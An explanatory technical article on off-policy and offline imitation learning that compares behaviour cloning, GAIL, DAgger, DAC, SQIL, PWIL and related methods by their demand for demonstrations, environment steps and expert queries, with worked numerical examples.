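# Off-policy and offline imitation learning: reusing data for sample efficiency, avoiding interaction for safety

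## What do on-policy, off-policy and offline mean in imitation learning?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The expert may be a human driver, a person guiding a robot arm by remote control, or another program. The recordings, called demonstrations, list the states the expert met and the actions the expert took. The learner gets no score for its own behaviour. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual reason for this approach, which is that people find it much harder to write a reward function for a task like driving than to demonstrate good behaviour.

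Driving was also one of the first uses of imitation learning. ALVINN, a system from 1989, learned to turn sensor readings into steering angles (Kostrikov, 2021, *Improving Sample Efficiency of Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*). Today engineers also train small language models to reproduce the outputs of larger ones, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) treats as imitation learning.

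Imitation learning methods differ in how they collect and reuse experience during training. On-policy methods let the partly trained learner act in the world and use each batch of experience for a single update. Off-policy methods store that experience and train on it repeatedly. Offline methods keep the learner from acting in the world until training is over. For a physical machine, the choice determines how long it has to run, and how much damage it can do, before it performs well.

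### A car as a decision process

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) studied how a program can learn to steer a kart round a track in the video game Super Tux Kart. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and the program set the steering to a value between −1 and 1 five times a second. A human player served as the expert.

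The usual mathematical model for such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states s (where the car is, which way it points, how fast it goes), a set of actions a (the steering values), a probability distribution over starting states, and a transition rule P(s′|s,a), which gives the probability of each next state s′ after the car takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the car got there. The full definition also includes a reward r(s,a), which measures how good action a is in state s. In imitation learning the learner never receives this reward, though researchers often use it afterwards to grade the result.

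A policy π assigns a probability π(a|s) to each action a in each state s. A rollout is one run of the policy in the environment, and an environment step is any action the learner takes in the environment during training. The return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards. Theorists often stop the sum after a fixed number of steps, the horizon H. Papers on algorithms more often multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

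How often a policy visits each state-action pair is its occupancy measure:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

For the car, the occupancy measure is a kind of heat map over track positions and steering values. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) relies on two facts about occupancy measures. The expected return of a policy is the sum of ρ_π(s,a) · r(s,a) over all pairs, and each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. A learner whose occupancy measure equals the expert's therefore earns the same expected return as the expert under any reward function, even an unspecified one.

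The value function Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. It obeys a recursion:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[Q^π(s′,a′)]

Here the next state s′ comes from the transition rule and the next action a′ comes from the policy. Actor-critic methods build on this with two neural networks. The critic estimates Q, and each training step uses a recorded transition (s,a,s′) to move its estimate of Q(s,a) towards r(s,a) + γQ(s′,a′). The actor is the policy, and training makes it more likely to choose actions with high Q estimates.

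Off-policy learning is possible because the critic's update needs the current policy only to supply a′. The transition (s,a,s′) can come from any policy, as Kostrikov notes. The car responds to a turn of the wheel in the same way whoever is steering, so an old record of that response is still accurate.

Actor-critic learning needs a reward, but an imitation learner isn't given one. It can either learn without a critic or construct a reward from the demonstrations.

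### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning (BC) does without. It treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning, with the state as input and the expert's action as the correct answer. Given N demonstrated pairs (sₖ,aₖ), training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions:

L(π) = −(1/N) · Σₖ log π(aₖ|sₖ)

If the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, that pair adds about 0.1 to the sum; at a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. For a policy that outputs a bell curve of fixed width around a steering value, minimizing the loss is the same as minimizing the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated steering. Apart from a constant, the loss also equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's action distributions, averaged over the states in the demonstrations. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution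 is from another.

Training takes no environment steps, so the car doesn't have to drive until training is finished. When the trained policy then drives the car, a small steering error puts it slightly off the expert's line, in a state that the demonstrations cover barely or not at all, and the policy is likely to make a larger error there. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, all variants of BC share this limit because the training data cover the expert's states but not the states that the policy's own errors produce.

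### GAIL, the on-policy starting point

Ho and Ermon instead constructed a reward. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), adapts an idea from image generation, in which one network produces images and a second learns to distinguish them from real ones. In GAIL, the policy produces state-action pairs by acting, and a classifier called the discriminator learns to distinguish them from the expert's pairs.

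The discriminator's output D(s,a) lies between 0 and 1. Ho and Ermon's own formulas make it high for the learner's pairs. Some later papers turn it round, among them *Learning from Guided Play* (2021) and the study by Orsini and colleagues, so that D(s,a) is the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert. In that notation, training the discriminator means maximising

E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(s,a))]

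where the averages run over the expert's pairs and over the current policy's pairs. The best possible discriminator is D(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a)), with ρ_E for the expert's occupancy measure. A pair that the expert produces three times as often as the learner gets 0.75. Once the two occupancy measures agree, D is 0.5 everywhere and the classifier does no better than a coin toss.

The reward for the policy is then

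r(s,a) = −log(1 − D(s,a))

which comes to 1.39 for a pair with D = 0.75, 0.69 at D = 0.5 and 0.29 at D = 0.25. (Other versions use log D, or log D − log(1 − D).) If the discriminator is at its optimum, a policy that lowers the objective above reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its occupancy measure and the expert's, a distance that is zero only when the two are equal. This is a stronger demand than BC makes. BC compares actions in the expert's states, while GAIL also compares which states the learner ends up in. A car that drifts off the expert's line earns little while it stays there, so training favours steering that brings it back.

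One iteration of the algorithm has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect a batch of state-action pairs.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, using this batch and the demonstrations.
3. Score the batch with the reward, estimate Q from it, and update the policy towards actions with higher Q. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the new policy's action probabilities may move from the old ones, on average over the states in the batch.

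The next iteration must collect new rollouts, because the update in step 3 is an average over the current policy's behavior and the previous rollouts came from an earlier version of the policy. This makes GAIL on-policy, and it means the method needs a lot of interaction with the environment.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using demonstrations of about 50 state-action pairs each. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, GAIL scored 3,614 with four demonstrations, against 3,571 for the expert and 51 for BC. On Reacher, in which an arm moves to a target, BC did better, scoring −11 with four demonstrations, against −67 for GAIL and −4 for the expert. GAIL's large margins over BC on the walking and running tasks are partly due to how the experimenters prepared the data. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, who copied the set-up in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), explain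 that it keeps only every twentieth step of a demonstration to make the task harder. They report that BC is competitive with GAIL when given the full recordings.

Kostrikov and colleagues also report that on most of these simulated tasks GAIL needed as few as 200 expert transitions, from four demonstrations, but as many as 25 million environment steps. Ho and Ermon set the same training length, 500 iterations of 50,000 steps, for four of the locomotion tasks, and 75 million steps for a simulated humanoid. In one comparison, replacing TRPO with PPO, a newer on-policy algorithm, reduced the 25 million steps to roughly 10 million.

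At five steering commands a second, the kart would have to drive continuously for about 58 days to complete 25 million steps. The 200 expert transitions would take 40 seconds, or about 13 minutes counting the steps that the thinning removed. Ho and Ermon wrote that GAIL needed about as much interaction as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward, so imitation spared them the work of designing a reward but saved hardly any interaction.

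Keeping the old batches is an obvious way to reduce the number of new samples needed. Kostrikov and colleagues stored past steps in a replay buffer and trained both the discriminator and an actor-critic learner from it, which makes adversarial imitation off-policy.

### DAgger and the expert on call

GAIL's learner finds out by trial and error which actions lead back to the expert's behaviour. If the expert is still available, asking them is quicker. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues tested on the kart, asks the expert in rounds.

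In the first round the expert drives, and BC on the resulting data gives a first policy. In the second round that policy drives. It will reach states that the expert never visited, and the expert labels every state it reaches with the correct steering value. The new labels join the old ones in a single dataset, and supervised learning on the whole dataset gives the policy for the next round. After the last round, one keeps the policy that did best in validation. The expert can also drive for a fraction of the steps in later rounds, so that a poor early policy does not fill the dataset with states that a better one would never visit. Ross and colleagues found that the plain version, with the expert driving only in the first round, often worked best.

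On the kart track, each round was one lap, or about 1,000 labels. After five rounds the policy almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. Plain BC did not improve as the expert drove more laps. The laps were much alike, and none included a recovery from a mistake. These numbers come from one track and a simple linear controller, so they will not carry over to other problems. But the contrast shows the benefit of having the expert label the states the learner visits.

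DAgger has its own drawbacks. Someone has to provide those thousands of labels during training, which Kostrikov considers too expensive and slow for real applications. The policy also has to drive while it is still bad. The game put a kart that fell off the track back in the middle of it, but a real car can't be reset this way.

### Three budgets

"Sample efficient" is ambiguous unless the kind of sample is specified. Ho and Ermon described GAIL as efficient in expert data and inefficient in environment interaction, and both descriptions are correct. It helps to count three things separately: the demonstrations recorded before training, the environment steps the learner takes during training, and the queries an interactive expert answers during training. Some offline methods also use supplementary data, which are transitions collected by other, often worse, policies.

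| Method | Demonstrations | Environment steps | Expert queries | Supplementary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Yes, often many | None | None | None |
| GAIL | Few | Very many, each batch used for one policy update | None | None |
| Off-policy adversarial imitation | Few | Fewer than GAIL, stored and reused | None | None |
| Offline imitation with supplementary data | Yes | None | None | Yes |
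| DAgger | First round only | Yes, in every later round | One for each state to label | None |

"None" under environment steps means that the learner takes no steps during training. Some driver or policy still had to take 100,000 steps to produce a log of 100,000 transitions, with whatever time and risk that involved. Offline methods save the most when the log already exists for another reason, as with the records of a vehicle fleet.

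Methods that use less of one budget also need more of another. BC can only make up for its lack of interaction with more demonstrations, and on the kart track that did not work. GAIL needs very few demonstrations because it uses many environment steps. DAgger uses the expert's time to get a correct action for each labelled state, while GAIL gets only a score for the action it tried.

### Off-policy, offline and online

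Off-policy learning uses data generated by other policies, including the learner's own earlier versions, and the learner usually keeps collecting more. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes offline learning as an extreme case of off-policy learning in which no new data ever arrives. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed datasets with a known reward, notes that some researchers call offline methods "fully off-policy". They are also called "batch" methods, but *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) warns that "batch" can also refer to methods that gather fresh data between batches. The 2020 tutorial uses "offline" to avoid that ambiguity.

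In off-policy learning, the replay buffer changes with the learner, because the newest policy keeps adding its own steps. Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2021), in *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this limits the gap between the actions in the buffer and the actions the current policy would choose. With a fixed dataset, the gap can grow without limit. An off-policy algorithm can run on a fixed dataset with data collection switched off, but if the critic then overestimates the value of an action that the dataset does not contain, no new data from the environment corrects the error.

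"Online" is harder to define because researchers use it in two ways. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of recent methods, calls a method online if it trains through interaction with the environment, so GAIL is online and BC is offline. Theorists often use the term more narrowly. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) use "online imitation learning" for a protocol in which the learner acts in the environment and the expert labels the right action at every state the learner reaches.

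DAgger is online under both definitions. GAIL is online only under the survey's definition, because its learner acts in the environment but never queries the expert. When Foster and colleagues conclude that the gap between offline and online imitation is smaller than theorists had thought, they are comparing BC with methods like DAgger, not GAIL.

Viano and colleagues call this same interactive protocol "on-policy" because the expert labels states from the learner's own rollouts. The stricter definition requires on-policy learning to use only data that the current policy has just generated. DAgger does not meet it, because each new policy trains on the labels from all earlier rounds. The names matter less than whether the learner acts during training and whether an expert answers questions while it does.

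### Fewer steps, or none

People who want less interaction may have either of two goals. One is to need fewer environment steps, because steps take time, cost money and wear down the machine. Off-policy adversarial imitation serves this goal. The learner still acts, but it learns more from each action.

The other goal is to train without taking any steps in the environment. This matters most for robots built from expensive hardware that share their surroundings with people and other costly devices, a setting mentioned in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020). An offline learner can't hit anyone during training because it never acts. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accordingly describes offline training as posing essentially no risk, though this doesn't cover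 how the finished policy will behave.

Improving sample efficiency does not necessarily make training safer. A method that needed a hundredth of GAIL's 25 million steps would be far more sample-efficient, but on a real road, at five steering commands a second, a half-trained policy would still have to drive for about 14 hours.

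## How does a replay buffer reduce the interaction that imitation needs?

On the locomotion tasks where GAIL trained for 25 million environment steps, it made only 500 policy updates. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), which Kostrikov and colleagues built around a replay buffer in 2018, makes about one update per environment step, or about a million in its first million steps. Each update is smaller than one of GAIL's because it uses a small random batch of stored steps, but the same step can contribute to many updates, so DAC needs less interaction, though more computation.

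### One round of DAC

DAC keeps GAIL's discriminator and its demonstrations. A round of training goes like this:

1. The current policy acts for one episode, with some random noise on its actions so that it tries new ones.
2. Each transition (s,a,s′) goes into the replay buffer, without a reward.
3. The discriminator trains on random batches, half from the buffer and half from the demonstrations, for as many gradient steps as the episode had environment steps.
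4. The actor and critic train for the same number of gradient steps. For each one, the algorithm draws a new batch from the buffer and computes its rewards with the newest discriminator.

DAC doesn't store rewards because they go out of date. The recorded transition stays accurate, but its reward depends on a discriminator that keeps changing. With the reward log D − log(1 − D), a pair that got D = 0.7 from an early discriminator had a reward of 0.85. If a better discriminator later gives it D = 0.2, its reward becomes −1.39.

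Step 4 uses TD3, an actor-critic algorithm whose policy outputs a single action for each state. A critic that learns from its own estimates tends to overrate some actions, and the actor then moves towards exactly those. TD3 therefore trains two critics and builds the target for both from the lower estimate:

y = r + γ · min(Q̄₁(s′,a′), Q̄₂(s′,a′))

The bars mark slowly updated copies of the two critics. Without these copies, every update to a critic would also shift the target it is trained to match.

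The discriminator also needs regularisation. It trains on the same few demonstrations thousands of times and can memorise them. It then gives nearly everything the learner does a score close to zero. Kostrikov and colleagues add a gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator's output from changing steeply between similar inputs. Blondé and colleagues later found that they could not get good off-policy results without keeping the learned reward smooth in this way.

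DAC's discriminator compares the expert's data with the whole replay buffer, which holds data from all the policies so far, rather than only the current policy's data. A statistical correction for this difference is hard to estimate, and Kostrikov and colleagues found that the method worked without it.

### SAM, a near twin

Blondé and Kalousis (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets*, arrived at much the same design at about the same time. Their method, SAM (Sample-efficient Adversarial Mimic), also trains a discriminator and an actor-critic learner from a replay buffer. The learner is DDPG, the single-critic predecessor of TD3. The discriminator trains first on the steps the policy has just taken and then on the buffer, so recent behaviour counts for more than in DAC. The critic also fits targets that add up several steps of reward before using its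 own estimate for the rest, which made learning faster and steadier.

Blondé and Kalousis tried replaying a transition more often when the critic's error on it was large. This often helps in ordinary reinforcement learning, but with it SAM no longer learned good policies consistently. They suspect the learned reward is the cause, because if the discriminator wrongly gives a transition a high reward, the critic's error on it is also large and the algorithm keeps replaying the mistake. They went back to drawing transitions uniformly.

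On five simulated tasks, with four random seeds each, SAM reached the expert's level with 10 to 100 times fewer environment steps than GAIL. It generally took more real time, because it spends so much time learning from old data. Blondé and Kalousis consider this worthwhile for robots and cars, where interaction is costly and dangerous.

### DAC's results

Kostrikov and colleagues tested DAC in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Following Ho and Ermon's set-up, they used four demonstrations and kept every twentieth step. They trained with ten random seeds and scored each policy over ten episodes. On average, DAC needed about a tenth as many environment steps as GAIL, and within the first million steps it scored higher than GAIL on every task.

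Only part of this saving comes from the buffer. DAC also replaces TRPO with TD3, adds the gradient penalty and changes what happens when an episode ends. This last change has little to do with sample efficiency, but it affects how much one can trust the scores of adversarial methods.

### Rewards at the end of an episode

GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), is never negative. Most implementations give no reward after an episode ends, so a learner can collect more reward by prolonging the episode, even when the expert finishes as fast as possible.

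Kostrikov and colleagues show this with three states: s₁, s₂ and a goal. The expert goes from s₁ to s₂ and on to the goal. Suppose the learner goes from s₁ to s₂, back to s₁, to s₂ again and only then to the goal. A fully trained discriminator gives these steps the following rewards:

| Step | Share of the expert's steps | Share of the learner's steps | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ to s₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
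| s₂ to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |
| s₂ back to s₁ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the two paths earn:

- direct: 0.693 + 0.99 · 1.099 ≈ 1.78
- looping: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² · 0.693 + 0.99³ · 1.099 ≈ 2.44

The discriminator correctly assigns zero reward to turning back, which the expert never does. But the detour lets the learner collect the reward for the first step twice. With these rewards, the direct path has the higher return only if the discount factor is below about 0.73, which is far too low for most control tasks.

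The reward log D has the opposite bias. It is never positive, so each further step lowers the total reward, and a learner that should be walking can gain by falling over at once. Log D − log(1 − D) can take either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's clumsy steps from the expert's. Most rewards are then negative, and the learner again gains by ending the episode early.

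DAC fixes this by adding an "absorbing" state, which the learner enters after the last real step of an episode and which leads only back to itself. The discriminator receives this state from both the expert's and the learner's episodes and gives it a reward like any other state, which the critic counts as continuing forever. If each episode in the example ends with one such entry, the expert's direct path now earns more than the looping path, about 97.7 against 96.4, because it reaches the final state two steps sooner.

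The bias is large enough to distort benchmark results. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a learner on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every pair, so the learner received the same reward at every step and no information about the expert. It still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than behaviour cloning. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls, so rewarding the learner for staying in the episode also rewards it for hopping. Part of GAIL's score on such tasks may therefore come from the reward formula rather than the demonstrations.

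The experiments also included tasks where speed matters, with a simulated Kuka robot arm reaching for a block or pushing one block next to another. People recorded the demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset and a hand controller. With the reward −log(1 − D) and no special treatment of episode ends, the learner failed completely even with 600 demonstrations, while DAC learned the tasks quickly.

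SAM uses −log(1 − D) without DAC's remedy, which Blondé and Kalousis regarded as ad hoc preprocessing. Their five tasks would not have exposed the bias, because four reward the robot or pendulum for staying upright and the fifth, Reacher, has episodes of fixed length.

### SQIL: a reward of one or zero

The discriminator causes much of the difficulty in DAC and SAM. Its rewards keep shifting under the critic, and it takes careful tuning. Several groups kept the buffer and dropped the adversarial game. (ValueDICE and IQ-Learn also do without a separate reward network, and they can run on demonstrations alone.)

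Soft Q imitation learning (*SQIL*; Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) replaces the learned reward with two constants. Every demonstrated step gets a reward of 1, and every step the learner takes gets 0, however good it is. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and half from the learner's own experience.

The learner can improve even though none of its own actions earn a reward, because the critic's value for an action includes the discounted value of the next state. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the critic values the demonstrated states at about 100, the sum of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on. If the car has drifted off the expert's line, steering back to a demonstrated state has a value of 0 + 0.99 · 100 = 99, while steering somewhere with no way back has a value of about 0. (Soft Q-learning also adds a bonus for randomness, which these numbers leave out.) Behaviour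 cloning can't make this distinction, because its loss doesn't depend on the next state.

Reddy and colleagues tested the idea in a car-racing game where the learner sees only images. They started the car at right angles to the track, a position that never appeared in the demonstrations. SQIL learned to make a tight turn through the grass and back onto the road, and averaged 375 points against the expert's 480. The behaviour-cloned car tended to drive straight on into the grass and averaged −45. From the normal starting position, the two methods did about equally well, with SQIL averaging 704 and behaviour cloning 698. GAIL scored below zero from both starting positions, even though this version used the same off-policy learning algorithm as SQIL. Reddy and colleagues attribute the gap between GAIL and SQIL to the difficulty of training a discriminator on images.

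In Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad, they also tested how much the environment steps contribute. These are the best success rates when the craft starts from a position that the demonstrations never visit:

| Training data and method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| SQIL | 0.89 |
| SQIL with the learner's steps replaced by random actions | 0.47 |
| SQIL with demonstrations only | 0.12 |
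| GAIL | 0.67 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.07 |
| Expert | 0.93 |

From the usual starting position, SQIL trained on demonstrations alone succeeded 87% of the time, about as often as full SQIL. Interaction mattered when the learner faced states outside the demonstrations, and steps its own policy chose were much more useful than random ones.

SQIL's labels are flawed because the same action in the same state gets a reward of 1 when it comes from a demonstration and 0 when it comes from the learner. As the learner improves, the buffer fills with expert-like steps labelled 0, which weakens the incentive to copy the expert. The average reward for copying the expert still never falls below 0.5, because half of each batch is demonstrations. Reddy and colleagues found that the weaker incentive did no harm if they stopped training when the critic's error reached its minimum.

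They also show that SQIL's updates, apart from a term for the value of the starting state, are those of behaviour cloning plus a penalty that ties the critic's estimate in each state to its estimate in the next. They did not prove that the learner ends up with the expert's occupancy measure. Ciosek (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, later proved for a related approach that if the expert always takes the same action in the same state, reinforcement learning with a suitable fixed reward recovers its behaviour. The proof also bounds how far the learner can deviate.

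*Sample Efficient Imitation Learning for Continuous Control* (Sasaki, Yohira and Kawaguchi, 2019) arrives at a similar design starting from GAIL. It aims to reduce interaction both to save time and to limit damage to the learner and its surroundings. Its critic learns values from the buffer without a separate reward function. In a later version, *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization* (Sen and Bhatnagar, 2025), the critic's targets contain a reward of 0 for demonstrated steps and −ln 2 (about −0.69) for the learner's steps. Both methods also bound the policy's outputs, because a policy that samples actions from a normal distribution will sometimes output more torque than the motor can produce. If the simulator simply clips such an action to the limit, the policy doesn't learn where the limit is.

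### PWIL: matching steps to demonstrations

SQIL gives all of the learner's steps the same reward. *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning* (PWIL; Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues, 2020) instead scores each step by its distance from the demonstrations.

The simplest case is an episode with as many steps as the demonstrations contain. At each step, the algorithm finds the nearest demonstrated state-action pair that is still available, computes the distance, and crosses that pair off the list. With d as the number of state and action variables together, the reward is

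r = 5 · exp(−5 · distance / √d)

so a perfect match earns 5. The list is complete again at the start of the next episode. If the lengths differ, the algorithm matches fractions of steps.

The sum of these distances over an episode is an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's. The Wasserstein distance is like the least total effort needed to move one heap of earth into the shape of another. Finding the true minimum would require knowing the whole episode in advance, but PWIL chooses its matches at each step, so it sometimes uses up a demonstrated pair that would have suited a later step better.

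Removing each demonstration pair once it has been matched also stops the learner from repeating one easy stretch of the demonstration, because each repeat has to be matched to a more distant pair. When Dadashi and colleagues let pairs be reused without limit, performance dropped sharply on three of the locomotion tasks.

"Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning" compared PWIL with DAC on six MuJoCo tasks, with ten seeds and a limit of a million environment steps, or 2.5 million for the humanoid. PWIL ended with higher scores on four tasks, about the same score on one and a lower score on Reacher. But DAC learned in fewer steps on three tasks and matched PWIL's speed on two others. PWIL's clearest success was the humanoid, which learned to run from a single subsampled demonstration, while DAC did badly even after an exhaustive hyperparameter search.

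Dadashi and colleagues add that such a search also uses environment steps, which published learning curves leave out. On a physical robot, these extra steps could easily outweigh a small advantage in the curves. PWIL has only two reward settings to tune, but it needs a sensible measure of distance. When Dadashi and colleagues stopped rescaling each variable by its spread in the demonstrations, scores fell on every task except Hopper.

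### D2-Imitation: sorting the buffer

Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)*, address SQIL's labelling problem by sorting the learner's steps into two buffers. They train a classifier once, before the learner starts to act, using the demonstrated state-action pairs as positive examples and the same states with random actions as negative examples. The classifier then estimates the probability that each step the learner takes is expert-like. Steps with a probability of at least 0.8 join the demonstrations in the positive buffer and get a reward of 1, while the rest go into the second buffer and get a reward of 0. TD3 trains on both buffers, and the learner's steps make up only a quarter of the samples it draws from the positive buffer.

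Like Ciosek's result, the derivation of these rewards assumes a deterministic expert, though the method also worked with demonstrations from random policies. The method also assumes, less obviously, that the classifier works on states outside its training data. All its training examples come from the expert's states, so its output for a car far off the expert's line is an extrapolation.

To test whether the sorting matters, Sun and colleagues removed the classifier and gave every learner step a reward of 0, as in SQIL. Training soon levelled off or collapsed, earlier with ten demonstrations than with twenty. Even at its best point in training, the policy performed worse than the expert. This variant used TD3 instead of SQIL's soft Q-learning, so the results count more against the zero-reward labels than against SQIL as published.

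With 20 demonstrations and 100,000 environment steps, D2-Imitation reached the expert's level sooner than DAC on two of four MuJoCo tasks and did slightly better on a third. Both were slow on HalfCheetah, a running robot. D2-Imitation took about 25 to 29 minutes of computing time for 50,000 steps, while DAC took 41 to 49.

### Demonstrations without actions

Except for some variants, these methods require the expert's action in each state, but a video shows only the states. *Off-Policy Imitation Learning from Observations* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2021) introduces OPOLO, which keeps a discriminator but trains it on pairs of successive states (s,s′), so it compares the learner's state transitions with the expert's.

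The buffer also records which action led from each state to the next, so a separate network can learn to infer the action from the two states. OPOLO applies this network to the expert's recordings, which lack actions, and nudges the policy towards the inferred ones. With four demonstrations and five seeds, it scored 5,784 on Ant, a four-legged robot, against 5,424 for DAC, which was given the expert's actions, and 5,545 for the expert. On Walker, OPOLO scored 3,803 and DAC 4,131. Behaviour cloning on inferred actions alone scored 1,530 on Ant and 421 on Walker. When Zhu and colleagues removed the inferred actions from OPOLO, its final scores hardly changed, but it learned somewhat more slowly on the harder tasks.

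### How few steps is few?

More recent step counts don't clearly improve on these results. On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot on uneven ground, Sen and Bhatnagar's method matched the expert's score of about 300 after 200,000 environment steps, using 100 demonstrations. GAIL learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower score. But Sun and colleagues had already reported scores of 308 for D2-Imitation and 298 for DAC on the same task after 50,000 steps, using 20 demonstrations and an expert that scored 302. The two experiments used different experts and code, so the fourfold difference in steps is only a rough guide. Sen and Bhatnagar also report that their policy's scores varied widely during training, which matters if someone has to decide when to stop training on a real machine.

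The task matters at least as much as the method. After the same 50,000 steps on Lunar Lander with continuous controls, D2-Imitation scored −35 and DAC −73, while the expert scored 181.

Another way to save environment steps is to pretrain before interaction begins. Ho and Ermon suggested that GAIL would learn faster if it started from a behaviour-cloned policy, though their experiments started from random networks. When Sun and colleagues tried this, too much cloning held GAIL back, probably because the policy had overfitted to the demonstrations. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) pretrains the reward as well as the policy.

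These step counts come from simulators, where a fall does no damage and the next episode starts at once. At five actions a second, a physical robot would take just under three hours for 50,000 steps and about eleven for 200,000, not counting the time to return it to the start after each episode.

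## When does reusing old data go wrong?

Old data is better suited to training the critic than the discriminator. The discriminator has to learn how the current policy's behaviour differs from the expert's, and data from earlier policies is poor evidence of what the current policy does.

### A mixture of past policies

DAC's discriminator compares the expert with the buffer's mixture of policies, not with the current policy alone. If ρ_B is the frequency of a pair in the buffer, the best possible discriminator is

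D(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a) / (ρ_E(s,a) + ρ_B(s,a))

This is 0.5 everywhere when the buffer as a whole matches the expert, whatever the current policy is doing.

Importance weighting would correct the mismatch. It multiplies the term for each buffer pair by the pair's frequency under the current policy, divided by its frequency in the buffer. Training the discriminator then means maximising

E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_buffer[(ρ_π(s,a) / ρ_B(s,a)) · log(1 − D(s,a))]

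With these weights, the average over the buffer equals the average over the current policy's own pairs, as long as the buffer contains every pair the policy visits.

Practitioners usually omit the weights. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the two frequencies are hard to estimate and that the weighted updates can have high variance. A policy network may give the probability of an action in a state, but how often the policy reaches that state also depends on the environment. If the policy now favours a pair that the buffer hardly contains, the few stored copies get very large weights and dominate the update.

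Weights cause less trouble when the algorithm sets the sampling probabilities itself. *SD2AIL* (2025) adds synthetic demonstrations to the expert's and draws a demonstration more often when the discriminator gives it a low score. It can offset this bias in the discriminator's loss because it knows the probability of each draw. (ValueDICE avoids the problem by rewriting the objective so that it needs no samples from the current policy.)

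A small example shows what can happen without weights. Suppose that in one state the expert picks action A 70% of the time, and the current policy has learned to do the same. Nine tenths of the buffer's data for this state come from earlier policies, which picked A only 10% of the time. A's share of the data for this state is then 0.9 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.7 = 0.16.

| Action | Share of the expert's choices | Share of the buffer | D | Reward log D − log(1 − D) |
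|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.81 | +1.48 |
| Other | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.26 | −1.03 |

On fresh data, both rewards would be 0 because the policy already matches the expert. The stale reward for A is 2.5 higher than for the other action, so a learner that maximises these rewards will pick A more than 70% of the time. If it always picks A, it has to add 1.8 new steps in this state for every stored one before A's share of the buffer reaches 70% and the reward for A drops to 0. Importance weights of about 4.4 for A and 0.36 for the other action would have corrected the shares from the start.

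The error is this large because the policy has changed a lot since it collected most of the data. If the earlier policies had picked A 60% of the time, the rewards would be only +0.14 and −0.26.

### How much old data is safe?

*Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Chen, Giammarino and colleagues, 2024) uses the same observation to prove that a learner can reuse data without importance weights and still converge. In each of K iterations, the algorithm adjusts the reward to widen the gap between the expert's return and the learner's, then adjusts the policy to narrow it.

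The reward is a table with one number for each state-action pair. The on-policy version of the algorithm raises a pair's reward in proportion to how much more often the expert produces it than the current policy does. The off-policy version compares the expert with an average over the N most recent policies instead. With the buffer from the example, this version would raise A's reward in proportion to 0.70 − 0.16 = 0.54, even though the reward should not change.

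Chen and colleagues measure the damage by the regret, which adds up the gap between the expert's return and the learner's over all K iterations, under whichever reward function makes the total largest. If the regret grows more slowly than K, the average gap shrinks to zero. Their bound on the regret has two terms that depend on N. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they are

- error from old data: H²|A|(N − 1)√K
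- error from having few samples: √(H³|S||A|K / (mN))

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the horizon and m is the number of new rollouts per iteration. More old data increases the first term and reduces the second. For the first term to grow more slowly than K, N must grow more slowly than √K, which mathematicians write as N = o(√K). If a run becomes a hundred times longer, the window of reusable policies can therefore grow, but in the long run by less than a factor of ten.

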